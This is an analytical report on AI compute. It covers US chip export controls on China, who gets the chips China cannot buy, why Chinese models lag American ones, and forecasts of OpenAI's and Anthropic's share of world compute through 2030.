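| Best exportable chip | B300's advantage in TPP | B300's advantage in TPP per dollar |
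|---|---|---|
| H20 | 23.6-fold | 5.16-fold |
| H200 | 3.54-fold | 2.57-fold |

The gap per dollar is smaller because the B300 costs more. It also better reflects what the controls cost a Chinese developer, because the developer can buy several slower chips in place of one fast one. The same budget buys twice as much TPP with H200s as with H20s.

These figures compare single chips rather than countries' stocks, and the B300's highest TPP comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which the H20 and H200 don't support. The gaps would be smaller in 8-bit operations, the measure used for H100-equivalents. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese laboratories with H200s could build supercomputers about as powerful as the best American ones for roughly 50% more money. President Trump has suggested that he might allow sales of a chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, slowed by 30 to 50%. According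 to another Institute for Progress analysis, such a chip would be 12 to 17 times as powerful as the H20, and so about twice as powerful as the H200.

The number of chips sold matters as much as their speed. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, if the United States exported 3 million H200s to China in 2026, China would receive more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

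According to the production figures that Feith quotes, US production in 2026 is at least 43 times Huawei's without exports. The 3 million H200s in this scenario equal about 850,000 B300s when converted by TPP. If China had them as well as Huawei's output, the same figures imply that the United States would have only six to eight times as much new compute as China, depending on whether Nvidia made the H200s in addition to its other chips or instead of some of them. Neither ratio includes smuggled chips or compute rented abroad.

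Nothing close to this scenario has happened. The Straits Times reports that Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China despite receiving some US licences, and that the Chinese government withheld approval for about 600,000 waiting to enter from Hong Kong. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to install 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned the applications without a decision. Approval would have roughly doubled the compute that Chinese companies use abroad.

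### Who gets the chips that China can't buy

Suppose chipmakers can produce 1 million chips, and Chinese companies would buy 200,000 of them. If a ban shuts those companies out and output stays the same, the other buyers share 1 million chips instead of 800,000. If they divide the chips in the same proportions as before, each gets 25% more. A developer that would have had 100,000 chips now has 125,000, and one that would have had 10,000 has 12,500. The first still has ten times as many as the second, but both have a larger share of the world's compute.

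The gain is smaller if the seller would have made extra chips for China.

| Fall in output after the ban | Chips left for other buyers | Change for each of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | +25% |
| 100,000 | 900,000 | +12.5% |
| 200,000 | 800,000 | 0 |
| 250,000 | 750,000 | −6.25% |

In the last row, other buyers lose because the ban reduces output by more than China would have bought. This could happen if Chinese revenue would have paid for new factories that also served other buyers. The top of the table is more realistic for 2026, because memory makers had sold out and could not expand quickly. The outcome should move down the table over several years, as suppliers adjust their investment to expected sales.

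The proportions may also change if chips go to the highest bidders. In the earlier contest among three developers that valued compute at $10 billion, $5 billion and $5 billion, the shares were 60%, 20% and 20%. If one of the smaller developers is Chinese and a ban removes it, the other's share rises to 33% and the leader's to 67%. The smaller developer gains proportionally more, and compute becomes cheaper because total spending falls from $4 billion to $3.33 billion. If the supplier favours its largest customers, the leader could gain proportionally more instead.

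China's actual share of new chips would probably be less than 20%. If world compute grew from 20 million H100e to about 52 million in 2026, the 3 million H200s in the Council's scenario would be around 9% of the new supply, and the 1.12 million that ByteDance and Alibaba wanted would be 3 to 4%. Diverting either amount would matter to a developer short of chips, but it would do little to change which American company has the most.

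The new limit on rentals could have a quicker effect, because it may free data centres that already have chips and power. In early November, according to ChinaTalk, Oracle called off a deal to rent Tencent 100,000 chips, reportedly for five years, after American officials raised concerns. Other developers can now compete for that capacity. But some planned sites may never open. Bankers have paused work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, and at least two of Nvidia's server partners have suspended deliveries to Southeast Asia. The chips could then go to buyers elsewhere. American cloud companies have an advantage in Southeast Asia because they are exempt from a licence requirement that applies to local ones.

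### Large firms and start-ups in China

Scarcity of compute probably favours China's large technology companies over its start-ups, though nobody has published a breakdown of compute by company. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, told The Straits Times that Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba are in the best position because they invested early in domestic data centres and hardware. He considers Moonshot and MiniMax the most vulnerable because they would have to rent compute from their rivals. Even DeepSeek faces a wait of more than a year for the latest chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system that connects 384 of its chips, costs $8 million, which Hutong Research considers too expensive for smaller developers.

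The large companies use more compute abroad than start-ups do, but they may depend on it less. Suppose a large company has 200,000 chips in China and 100,000 abroad, while a start-up rents 5,000 in China and 15,000 abroad. Without foreign compute, the large company loses a third of its chips and the start-up loses three-quarters. The large company then has 40 times as many chips as the start-up, up from 15 times.

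Companies don't all fit neatly into the two groups. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Lin cites the consultant Paul Triolo, who says that Moonshot and Alibaba both rely heavily on overseas data centres. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reports that Alibaba may have to change some of its plans to expand abroad, and that Tencent expects delays to its next models. ByteDance may have more protection. ChinaTalk thinks ByteDance is the video company that provides 69% of the revenue of DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites. If ByteDance uses that compute only for recommender systems, it can keep the compute under the rule's exemption. It could also move more of its recommender work abroad and train models on the chips this frees in China.

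Many Chinese chip designers also rely on foreign factories, which limits the advantage of designing their own chips. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance and Baidu after BIS tightened its rules for foundries. Huawei is less exposed because it can use Chinese factories, although it still needs memory.

Chan, a specialist on Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that a shortage of money would hold back China's AI start-ups even without export controls. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. The US limit of 75,000 H200s per customer might have helped start-ups, since it would have restricted large companies much more than small ones.

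So far, the scarcity of compute has not kept start-ups from building China's best models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max on the ECI in August 2026, and DeepSeek and Zhipu have also competed with much larger companies. But Chinese start-ups could still rent foreign compute when these models came out.

### Two explanations of the Chinese lag

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months, and by seven on average. One explanation is that the controls hold Chinese developers back, and that the lag would be longer if those developers couldn't use American chips and models.

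Heffernan reports a calculation by the Institute for Progress that supports this. A 16-fold disadvantage in training compute should put China about 13 months behind, but the actual lag is about 6.5 months. The institute attributes the difference to distillation of American models. The 13-month estimate agrees with the figures used earlier. If 10% more compute adds 0.6 ECI points, a 16-fold advantage is worth about 17 points, or 12 to 15 months of progress.

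The estimate of how much distillation has shortened the lag depends heavily on the compute ratio. If the disadvantage were sevenfold, as the customs records suggest for all compute, the expected lag would be nine to ten months. Distillation would then have shortened it by only about three months, and better methods could easily explain some of that reduction.

Chinese developers also seem to need American hardware for their strongest models. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group built their latest models with Blackwell chips (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). DePue inferred this from the models themselves, and the developers could have used rented or smuggled chips. ServerNews reports that American-designed chips provide about 65% of Chinese compute.

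The chip shortage caused by export controls may also push Chinese developers to use compute more efficiently and give Chinese chipmakers customers they would not otherwise have. DeepSeek reportedly trained on a few thousand H800s and reorganised its calculations to cope with the slower connections between these chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* describes further adaptations, such as processing many users' requests together. But it also reports that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still served most of its users on Western hardware.

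Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that any performance gap will last. They note that Chinese companies already make an older type of high-bandwidth memory and planned to ship a newer one by 2026. They also cite Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which did not stop the technology from spreading to the United States and continental Europe. That example is better evidence about whether technology eventually spreads than about whether a rival stays several months behind. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, likewise expects Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips in the long run, though he says the latest rule "sets everyone back in China".

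Both explanations can be correct over different periods. Controls could delay Chinese models for several years and still lead to a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s. It is harder to estimate how large the lag would be without controls. Goldman Sachs projections quoted by Heffernan put 2026 capital spending at $764 billion for the largest American cloud companies and $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts. This 7.5-fold difference could account for the gap in compute by location, which is about as large. But low Chinese spending may itself be partly a result of the controls, because Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy better chips.

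### Evidence that could separate them

If scarcity makes developers more efficient, Chinese developers should get more capability from each unit of compute than equally small developers in countries not subject to the controls. The earlier study by Mertens and colleagues found only a 2.3-fold advantage for DeepSeek over small developers, and distillation could explain some of it. A better test would compare companies with similar budgets and the same access to stronger models.

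The timing of releases could also help show whether compute is the main constraint. If it is, the lag should grow after the rules tighten and shrink after they loosen, with a delay of about one model generation. According to Lin, Chan told Voice of America that measures against distillation will mainly slow updates to existing models, while limits on rented compute will slow the large training runs behind new flagship models. Delays to flagship models alone would therefore point to compute. The strongest evidence for domestic chips would be a leading model that a Chinese developer trained entirely on Chinese hardware, along with Chinese chip output that grew faster than Nvidia's.

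The November 2026 rule on rented compute may provide such a test, but not yet. Some existing operators have until February 17, 2027 to obtain licences, and BIS has not said what factors it will consider. Much of the training for models released in the next few months will also predate the rule.

ChinaTalk has estimated how much later the rule would make Chinese companies reach a given amount of compute in large clusters. In its model, each additional tenth of rented compute that the rule stops increases the delay by the end of 2028 by slightly more than a month, so the six months in the article's title assumes that the rule stops a little over half. The result depends on how many licences BIS grants, how broadly it interprets the exemption for recommender systems, and how much compute reaches Chinese companies through intermediaries. A delay in compute may not delay capability equally, because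 developers can still copy or distil stronger models.

The cause of the first reported delays is hard to identify. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but was behind schedule by November 26, a week after the rule took effect. One source told Reuters that the rule could push the release into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot said the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all foreign compute. But Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted distillation by both companies, and OpenAI has disrupted an attempt that it linked partly to people associated with Moonshot. If Chinese models fall further behind in early 2027, the cause could be the loss of rented chips or the loss of access to American models for distillation.

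## Forecasts of compute shares to 2030

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Forecasts and announced plans imply that their combined share will be somewhere from a fifth to more than half by the end of 2028, and much of the difference comes from how the share is estimated.

One way to forecast a developer's share of compute is to extend growth rates. If the developer's compute has been quadrupling every year while the world's has tripled, the forecaster assumes that both trends will continue and calculates the share. This method becomes unreliable once there are too few new chips to sustain those rates. The other way is to add up the capacity that developers and their suppliers have announced, usually in gigawatts of electrical power. These totals leave out contracts that nobody has signed yet and include some sites that will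 open late or never. Even existing sites are hard to count. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 of them, which hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

### Recent growth

The five leading developers' combined compute grew about fourfold in 2025.

| Developer | December 2024 (H100e) | December 2025 (H100e) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,743,000 | 4.5-fold |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 3.8-fold |
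| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 5.7-fold |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 4.0-fold |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 3.0-fold |
| All five | 1,464,000 | 6,127,000 | 4.2-fold |

The 2024 estimates are less certain than those for 2025. Epoch AI gives DeepMind a 90% interval of 214,000 to 775,000 for 2024, so DeepMind's compute could have grown twofold to sevenfold.

The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, but it may now be growing more slowly. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Growth in a single quarter can also differ widely from the trend. Broadcom's shipments of Google's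 TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e, more than OpenAI had used in total nine months earlier.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power probably kept growing faster than the world total in 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, triple what it spent in 2025. Other forecasters expected each company to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by December. Epoch AI infers from these figures that the companies' compute, measured in H100 equivalents, would again grow roughly fourfold in a year.

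### When new supply runs out

Epoch AI illustrates the consequences with two developers that together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Their combined share grows by a third each year, reaching 40% after about two and a half years and passing 80% before the end of the fifth year. The table sets the initial world total at 100.

| Year | World compute | Two developers' compute | Their share | Part of the year's new supply they need |
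|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% | – |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 84% | 95% |
| 6 | 72,900 | 81,920 | 112% | 126% |

The sixth year is impossible, because the two developers would need more chips than the world makes. If developers multiply their compute by *d* each year and the world multiplies its own by *w*, then

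part of new supply needed = developers' share × (*d* − 1)/(*w* − 1)

If the developers' compute grows fourfold a year (*d* = 4) and the world's grows threefold (*w* = 3), the developers' share of new supply must be 1.5 times their existing share of the world's compute. They would therefore need all the new supply once they held two-thirds of the world's compute. If the world total grows only 2.5-fold a year, they would need all of it once they held half. At that slower rate, developers starting with a 20% share would need 40% of new supply in the first year, 64% in the second and slightly more than all of it in the third.

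The limit comes even sooner if all the leading developers grow this fast. The top five had 38% of operating compute at the start of 2026. If their compute quadrupled every year while total world compute tripled, they would need 57% of new supply in the first year, 76% in the second and all of it in the third.

Developers can briefly grow faster than total supply by taking over chips that others already use, as Anthropic did at Colossus 1, but long contracts tie up much of the existing stock. Eventually the leaders' compute can grow only as fast as total supply, so for it to keep quadrupling every year, the whole industry would have to quadruple its output every year.

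Sustaining that growth would be extremely expensive. Epoch AI estimates that chips deliver about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so spending would have to triple annually. In 2025 compute per dollar seems to have improved faster, by around 60%, and at that rate spending would have to grow 2.5-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, which is almost 1% of world output, capital expenditure would reach $16 trillion to $29 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates the economy. Otherwise the leaders' growth must slow, though it need not stop, since even constant spending adds new and better chips every year.

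### The AI 2027 forecast

One older forecast can already be checked against the estimates for 2025. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimated how much compute the world and its leading AI developer would have by December 2027. It was one of several supporting studies published in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid AI progress.

Dean expects computing power per unit of chip area to grow 1.35-fold a year and the chip area produced to grow 1.65-fold, for combined growth of about 2.25-fold a year. Packaging and high-bandwidth memory limit how fast production can grow. He assumes that manufacturers will double their capacity for both each year, then reduces the gain because newer chips are harder to make. He projects that the world's stock will rise from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

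He then divides the stock among owners. For 2025, he multiplies each large buyer's announced capital spending by the fraction he expects to go to AI servers. Microsoft, for example, had announced $80 billion, and he assumes 70% will go to servers. At about $23,000 per H100e, that $56 billion adds 2.4 million H100e. He had no budgets for 2027, so he adjusts the shares using his own judgement of how fast each company's AI business will grow.

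Finally, Dean assigns the owners' chips to users. In his forecast, OpenAI stands in for whichever developer is ahead, and its share of world compute rises from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027. He expects the leader to own only about 6% of the world's chips, so it would rent most of the compute it uses. He also gives a range of 15 to 20% for each of the two or three largest developers.

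The table compares his figures for the end of 2025 with Epoch AI's later estimates. The forecast for each company adds the purchases he expected it to make in 2025 to his estimate of what it had before.

| | Dean's forecast | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold, of which about 16 million operating |
| Leading developer's share | About 9% | 9% of chips sold, 11% of those operating |
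| Chips owned by Google | 4.0 million H100e | 5.0 million |
| Chips owned by Meta | 2.7 million H100e | 2.3 million |
| xAI's compute | 1.5 million H100e | 0.6 million |

The forecast of the leading developer's share was almost exactly right. Dean's least accurate forecast was of xAI's compute, which he based on the company's announcement that it would spend about $30 billion on servers.

In Dean's accurate forecasts, two errors partly cancelled out because he overestimated initial compute and underestimated its growth. He thought OpenAI had 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 384,000, and he expected its compute to grow about 3.5-fold in 2025, but it grew 4.5-fold. His starting figure for the world total was also too high, and he expected that total to double, but it tripled. If growth continues at 2.5-fold a year, the world will have about 125 million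 H100e at the end of 2027 rather than the 100 million he forecast, and a developer will need 25 million for a 20% share. He also expected spending on AI data centres to reach $1 trillion in 2027, but capital spending was already approaching that annual rate in 2026.

Dean's forecast for China is harder to check. He expects Chinese users to keep about 13% of the world's compute, including chips rented abroad or smuggled. Epoch AI's 5% estimate for the end of 2025 excludes both, while ChinaTalk's broader count for April 2026 is about 10%. Dean also expects China to devote 90% of its compute to advanced general-purpose AI, up from 20% in late 2024, as it moves toward a single national project. That would make its frontier effort in 2027 far larger than its total compute alone suggests.

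### A majority for two developers by 2028

In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, an interview from August 2026, SemiAnalysis founder Patel expects Anthropic and OpenAI to control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028 if current trends continue. He argues that they can outbid everyone else because they earn more from each chip. Large buyers typically rent a megawatt of AI compute for $10 million to $15 million a year, and he says Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one.

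Patel expects the world to add 30 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026, 50 in 2027 and about 70 in 2028. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic will take about 30% of the new capacity in 2026 and 40 to 50% in 2027. The table uses 45% for 2027 and extends the rise to 60% in 2028. Its starting capacity is 3.3 gigawatts for the two developers and 20 gigawatts for the world, roughly enough to power 16 million H100e.

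| End of year | World adds | Part the two take | World total | Two developers' total | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | – | – | 20 GW | 3.3 GW | 17% |
| 2026 | 30 GW | 30% | 50 GW | 12 GW | 25% |
| 2027 | 50 GW | 45% | 100 GW | 35 GW | 35% |
| 2028 | 70 GW | 60% | 170 GW | 77 GW | 45% |

This is a large share but still a minority. However, Patel is talking about compute rather than power. The two developers' share of compute would be higher than their share of power, because their chips would be newer than average and newer chips do more per watt. If each year's chips do 1.26 times as much per watt as the last, the historical trend that Dean uses, the two developers would have 48% of compute. If efficiency doubled every year, which is close to what Patel suggests, they would have 53%.

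His forecast therefore depends on 2028, because buyers that never take more than half of new supply can't come to own or use more than half of the total. It also depends on how much capacity existed at the start of 2026. Patel agrees with his interviewer that the world will have over 200 gigawatts by the end of 2028, but the additions he forecasts come to only 150. A total of 200 would require about 50 gigawatts at the start of 2026, more than twice what Epoch AI's chip counts imply. It would also reduce the two developers' share of power to 38%.

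If construction slows and the world adds 40 gigawatts in 2027 and 50 in 2028, instead of 50 and 70, their share could rise or fall, depending on whose projects are late.

| Construction | World total, end of 2028 | Two developers' total | Share of power | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's pace | 170 GW | 77 GW | 45% | 48% |
| Slower, everyone loses the same proportion | 140 GW | 60 GW | 43% | 47% |
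| Slower, only other users lose | 140 GW | 77 GW | 55% | 61% |
| Slower, only the two developers lose | 140 GW | 47 GW | 33% | 35% |

A general slowdown hardly changes the shares. If the two developers have firmer contracts than other users, delays could even give them the majority that Patel predicts. But if the delays mostly affect the huge new campuses built for them, their share would be only about a third.

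Patel is less confident about the interviewer's suggestion that the two developers might have 100 gigawatts by the end of 2028. He says this would take 70 to 80% of that year's new supply, though by his own yearly figures it would take more than 90%. He doubts that Google, Meta and Amazon would sell that much, and thinks the two developers would have to pay $25 million to $50 million a megawatt. He points out that at today's rents almost anyone can make money by downloading a good open-weight model and selling access to it, so the other bidders won't give up easily.

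Google may be the hardest bidder to displace. According to Epoch AI, it has agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026. Patel puts the price at about $40 million a megawatt per year, well above the usual rate. Google already has the most AI chips in the world, and its willingness to pay so much for more is hard to square with Patel's argument, which depends on OpenAI and Anthropic valuing compute more than anyone else. He names Meta and SpaceX as the only plausible third competitors, because they build data centres before finding tenants and can decide later whether to use the chips or rent them out.

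Patel expects China to have at most 30 gigawatts in 2028, or 18% of the world total of 170 gigawatts. Many of its chips would be weaker domestic ones. He thinks China could reasonably add 50 gigawatts in 2029, but that these would be equivalent to only 20 gigawatts of American chips. If the same ratio applied to all 30 gigawatts in 2028, China would have about 8% of the world's compute that year.

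### What the developers say they will build

OpenAI's own plans are more modest than Patel's forecast. In a leaked memo from April 2026, described in Tangermann's *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*, OpenAI said it planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030. It estimated that Anthropic would have 7 to 8 gigawatts by the end of 2027 and described its own lead as "materially ahead and widening".

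Anthropic's later deals make that estimate look too low. The same month, Anthropic announced up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon, with nearly 1 gigawatt due by the end of 2026. Anthropic signed for at least 14.8 gigawatts between October 2025 and early September 2026, according to a count by The Information cited in Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Amazon and Google account for 11 of those gigawatts, spread over about ten years. Broadcom expects Anthropic to need 5 gigawatts of Broadcom chips in 2027 and another 10 in 2028, according to 22V Research. If Anthropic ends 2026 with 5 gigawatts and installs all 5 gigawatts of Broadcom chips in 2027, it will have at least 10 gigawatts at the end of that year.

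OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, the figure Epoch AI uses as an illustration, its lead over Anthropic would be about 20%, compared with 60% on the memo's figures. The two could be level by the end of the decade. 22V Research expects Anthropic to have more than 30 gigawatts by then too, but warns that its timing may be imprecise.

These plans imply a slowdown that the growth-rate method leaves out. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025. It would have to grow 2.5-fold a year to reach 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, but only 1.4-fold a year after that to reach 30 gigawatts by the end of 2030. On that path, OpenAI would have about 16 gigawatts at the end of 2028, and Anthropic would have about 20 if it installed Broadcom's chips on schedule. Together they would have 21% of Patel's 170 gigawatts, less than half the share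 his own figures imply.

The difference grows after 2028. Patel expects the world to add 90 to 100 gigawatts in 2029. If it adds another 100 in 2030, the total will be around 365. With 30 gigawatts each, the two developers would together have 16% of that, a slightly smaller share than in 2025. So either the developers will go well beyond their current plans or the rest of the world will need much less than Patel expects.

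The first is quite likely, since Anthropic buys most of its capacity only 12 to 18 months ahead and has repeatedly raised its commitments. Plans for 2030 are therefore closer to a minimum than a forecast, though they can also fall. Tangermann reports that OpenAI's $600 billion spending plan was less than half what it had originally promised. Parekh reports that OpenAI has since raised its forecast for compute spending through 2030 from $665 billion to about $750 billion.

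The $750 billion is roughly enough for 30 gigawatts, but only at low rents. If OpenAI's capacity follows the path above, it will pay for about 72 gigawatt-years of compute between 2026 and 2030. At $10 million to $15 million per megawatt per year, that would cost $720 billion to $1.1 trillion. At the $25 million or more that Patel thinks the two would have to pay for most of the world's compute, it would cost at least $1.8 trillion.

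OpenAI's plan may also provide less computing power than it appears to. If the 30 gigawatts include cooling and other uses, the computing equipment would get between 18 and 27 gigawatts.

### Chips, power and construction

Memory should limit supply through 2027, but advanced logic could become the tighter limit afterwards. Dean expects a shortage of logic wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips, to slow the growth of chip production from 1.65-fold to around 1.25-fold a year. If chips kept improving at the rate he usually assumes, new compute would then grow about 1.7-fold a year, and developers that tried to keep quadrupling their compute each year would very quickly exhaust the new supply.

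The same limit is a problem for Patel's 70 gigawatts. His interviewer credits him with an estimate that one gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips takes 61,000 advanced logic wafers, so 70 gigawatts would take 4.3 million. Dean estimates that TSMC made about 2.5 million wafers of the relevant kinds in 2023 and was adding 15% a year, which would give 5 million in 2028. The 70 gigawatts would need about 85% of that 2028 output, unless TSMC expands faster or newer chips need fewer wafers per gigawatt. AI chips used about 12% of advanced logic in 2025. Patel says suppliers far up the supply chain, such as the maker of mirrors for lithography machines, are slow to respond to demand for AI.

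Power is a tighter limit in some places than in others. Patel says 70% of new AI capacity, measured in watts, is in the United States. If the same share applied to his 170 gigawatts, American sites would draw about 120 gigawatts, or 9% of the generating capacity Dean projects for the country in 2027. Cooling would add to that. Patel also expects proposed or actual restrictions on data centres in New York, Texas and Ohio to reduce supply and raise costs.

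Many projects are already late. Tangermann cites reports that developers had delayed or cancelled about half of the data centres due to open in the United States, partly because of shortages of electrical components. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* also notes that new capacity is coming online much more slowly than it was announced. The leading AI developers may still get as much computing power as they planned, because they can rent it elsewhere. But any forecast that assumes announced capacity will open on schedule is probably too high for the next year or two.

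### Money, demand and pauses

Patel says SemiAnalysis expects about $11 trillion of capital spending on AI between 2024 and 2029, of which about $5 trillion would have to be borrowed. The largest cloud companies now spend nearly all the cash they generate and also borrow. Patel guesses that Meta's borrowing rate could rise from between 5 and 6% to about 8%. Parekh puts the cost of a gigawatt at $50 billion or more, so an extra 2.5 percentage points of interest would add about $1.25 billion a year per gigawatt, or 8 to 12% of the usual rent. Developers earning several times their rent could afford that. The greater danger is that lenders refuse to lend at any reasonable rate. That would hurt Google and Meta, which have large advertising profits, less than developers that depend on their suppliers' borrowing.

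Weak demand for AI would slow the two developers' new orders, but it might not reduce their share of compute for some time. They would still have the capacity they had promised to pay for, while customers with shorter contracts could cut back, so the developers' share could even rise as their finances got worse. A fall in demand for only their models would be more damaging to their share, because cloud companies could then rent new chips to the developers' competitors.

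A short pause in training has little direct effect on these forecasts. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in summer 2026 but kept its chips, so its share of compute did not change. Patel worries more about developers holding back their best models. Anthropic could no longer pay the $40 million that Google pays SpaceX if its revenue fell from $50 million to $25 million a megawatt.

A long pause could have a larger effect if it stopped developers from signing contracts. In Epoch AI's illustration, if the two developers only kept pace with the rest of the world for a year, their share would not change during that year and they would reach 40% a year later. If the pause applied only to them, competitors could use that year to sign contracts of five years or more for chips and power.
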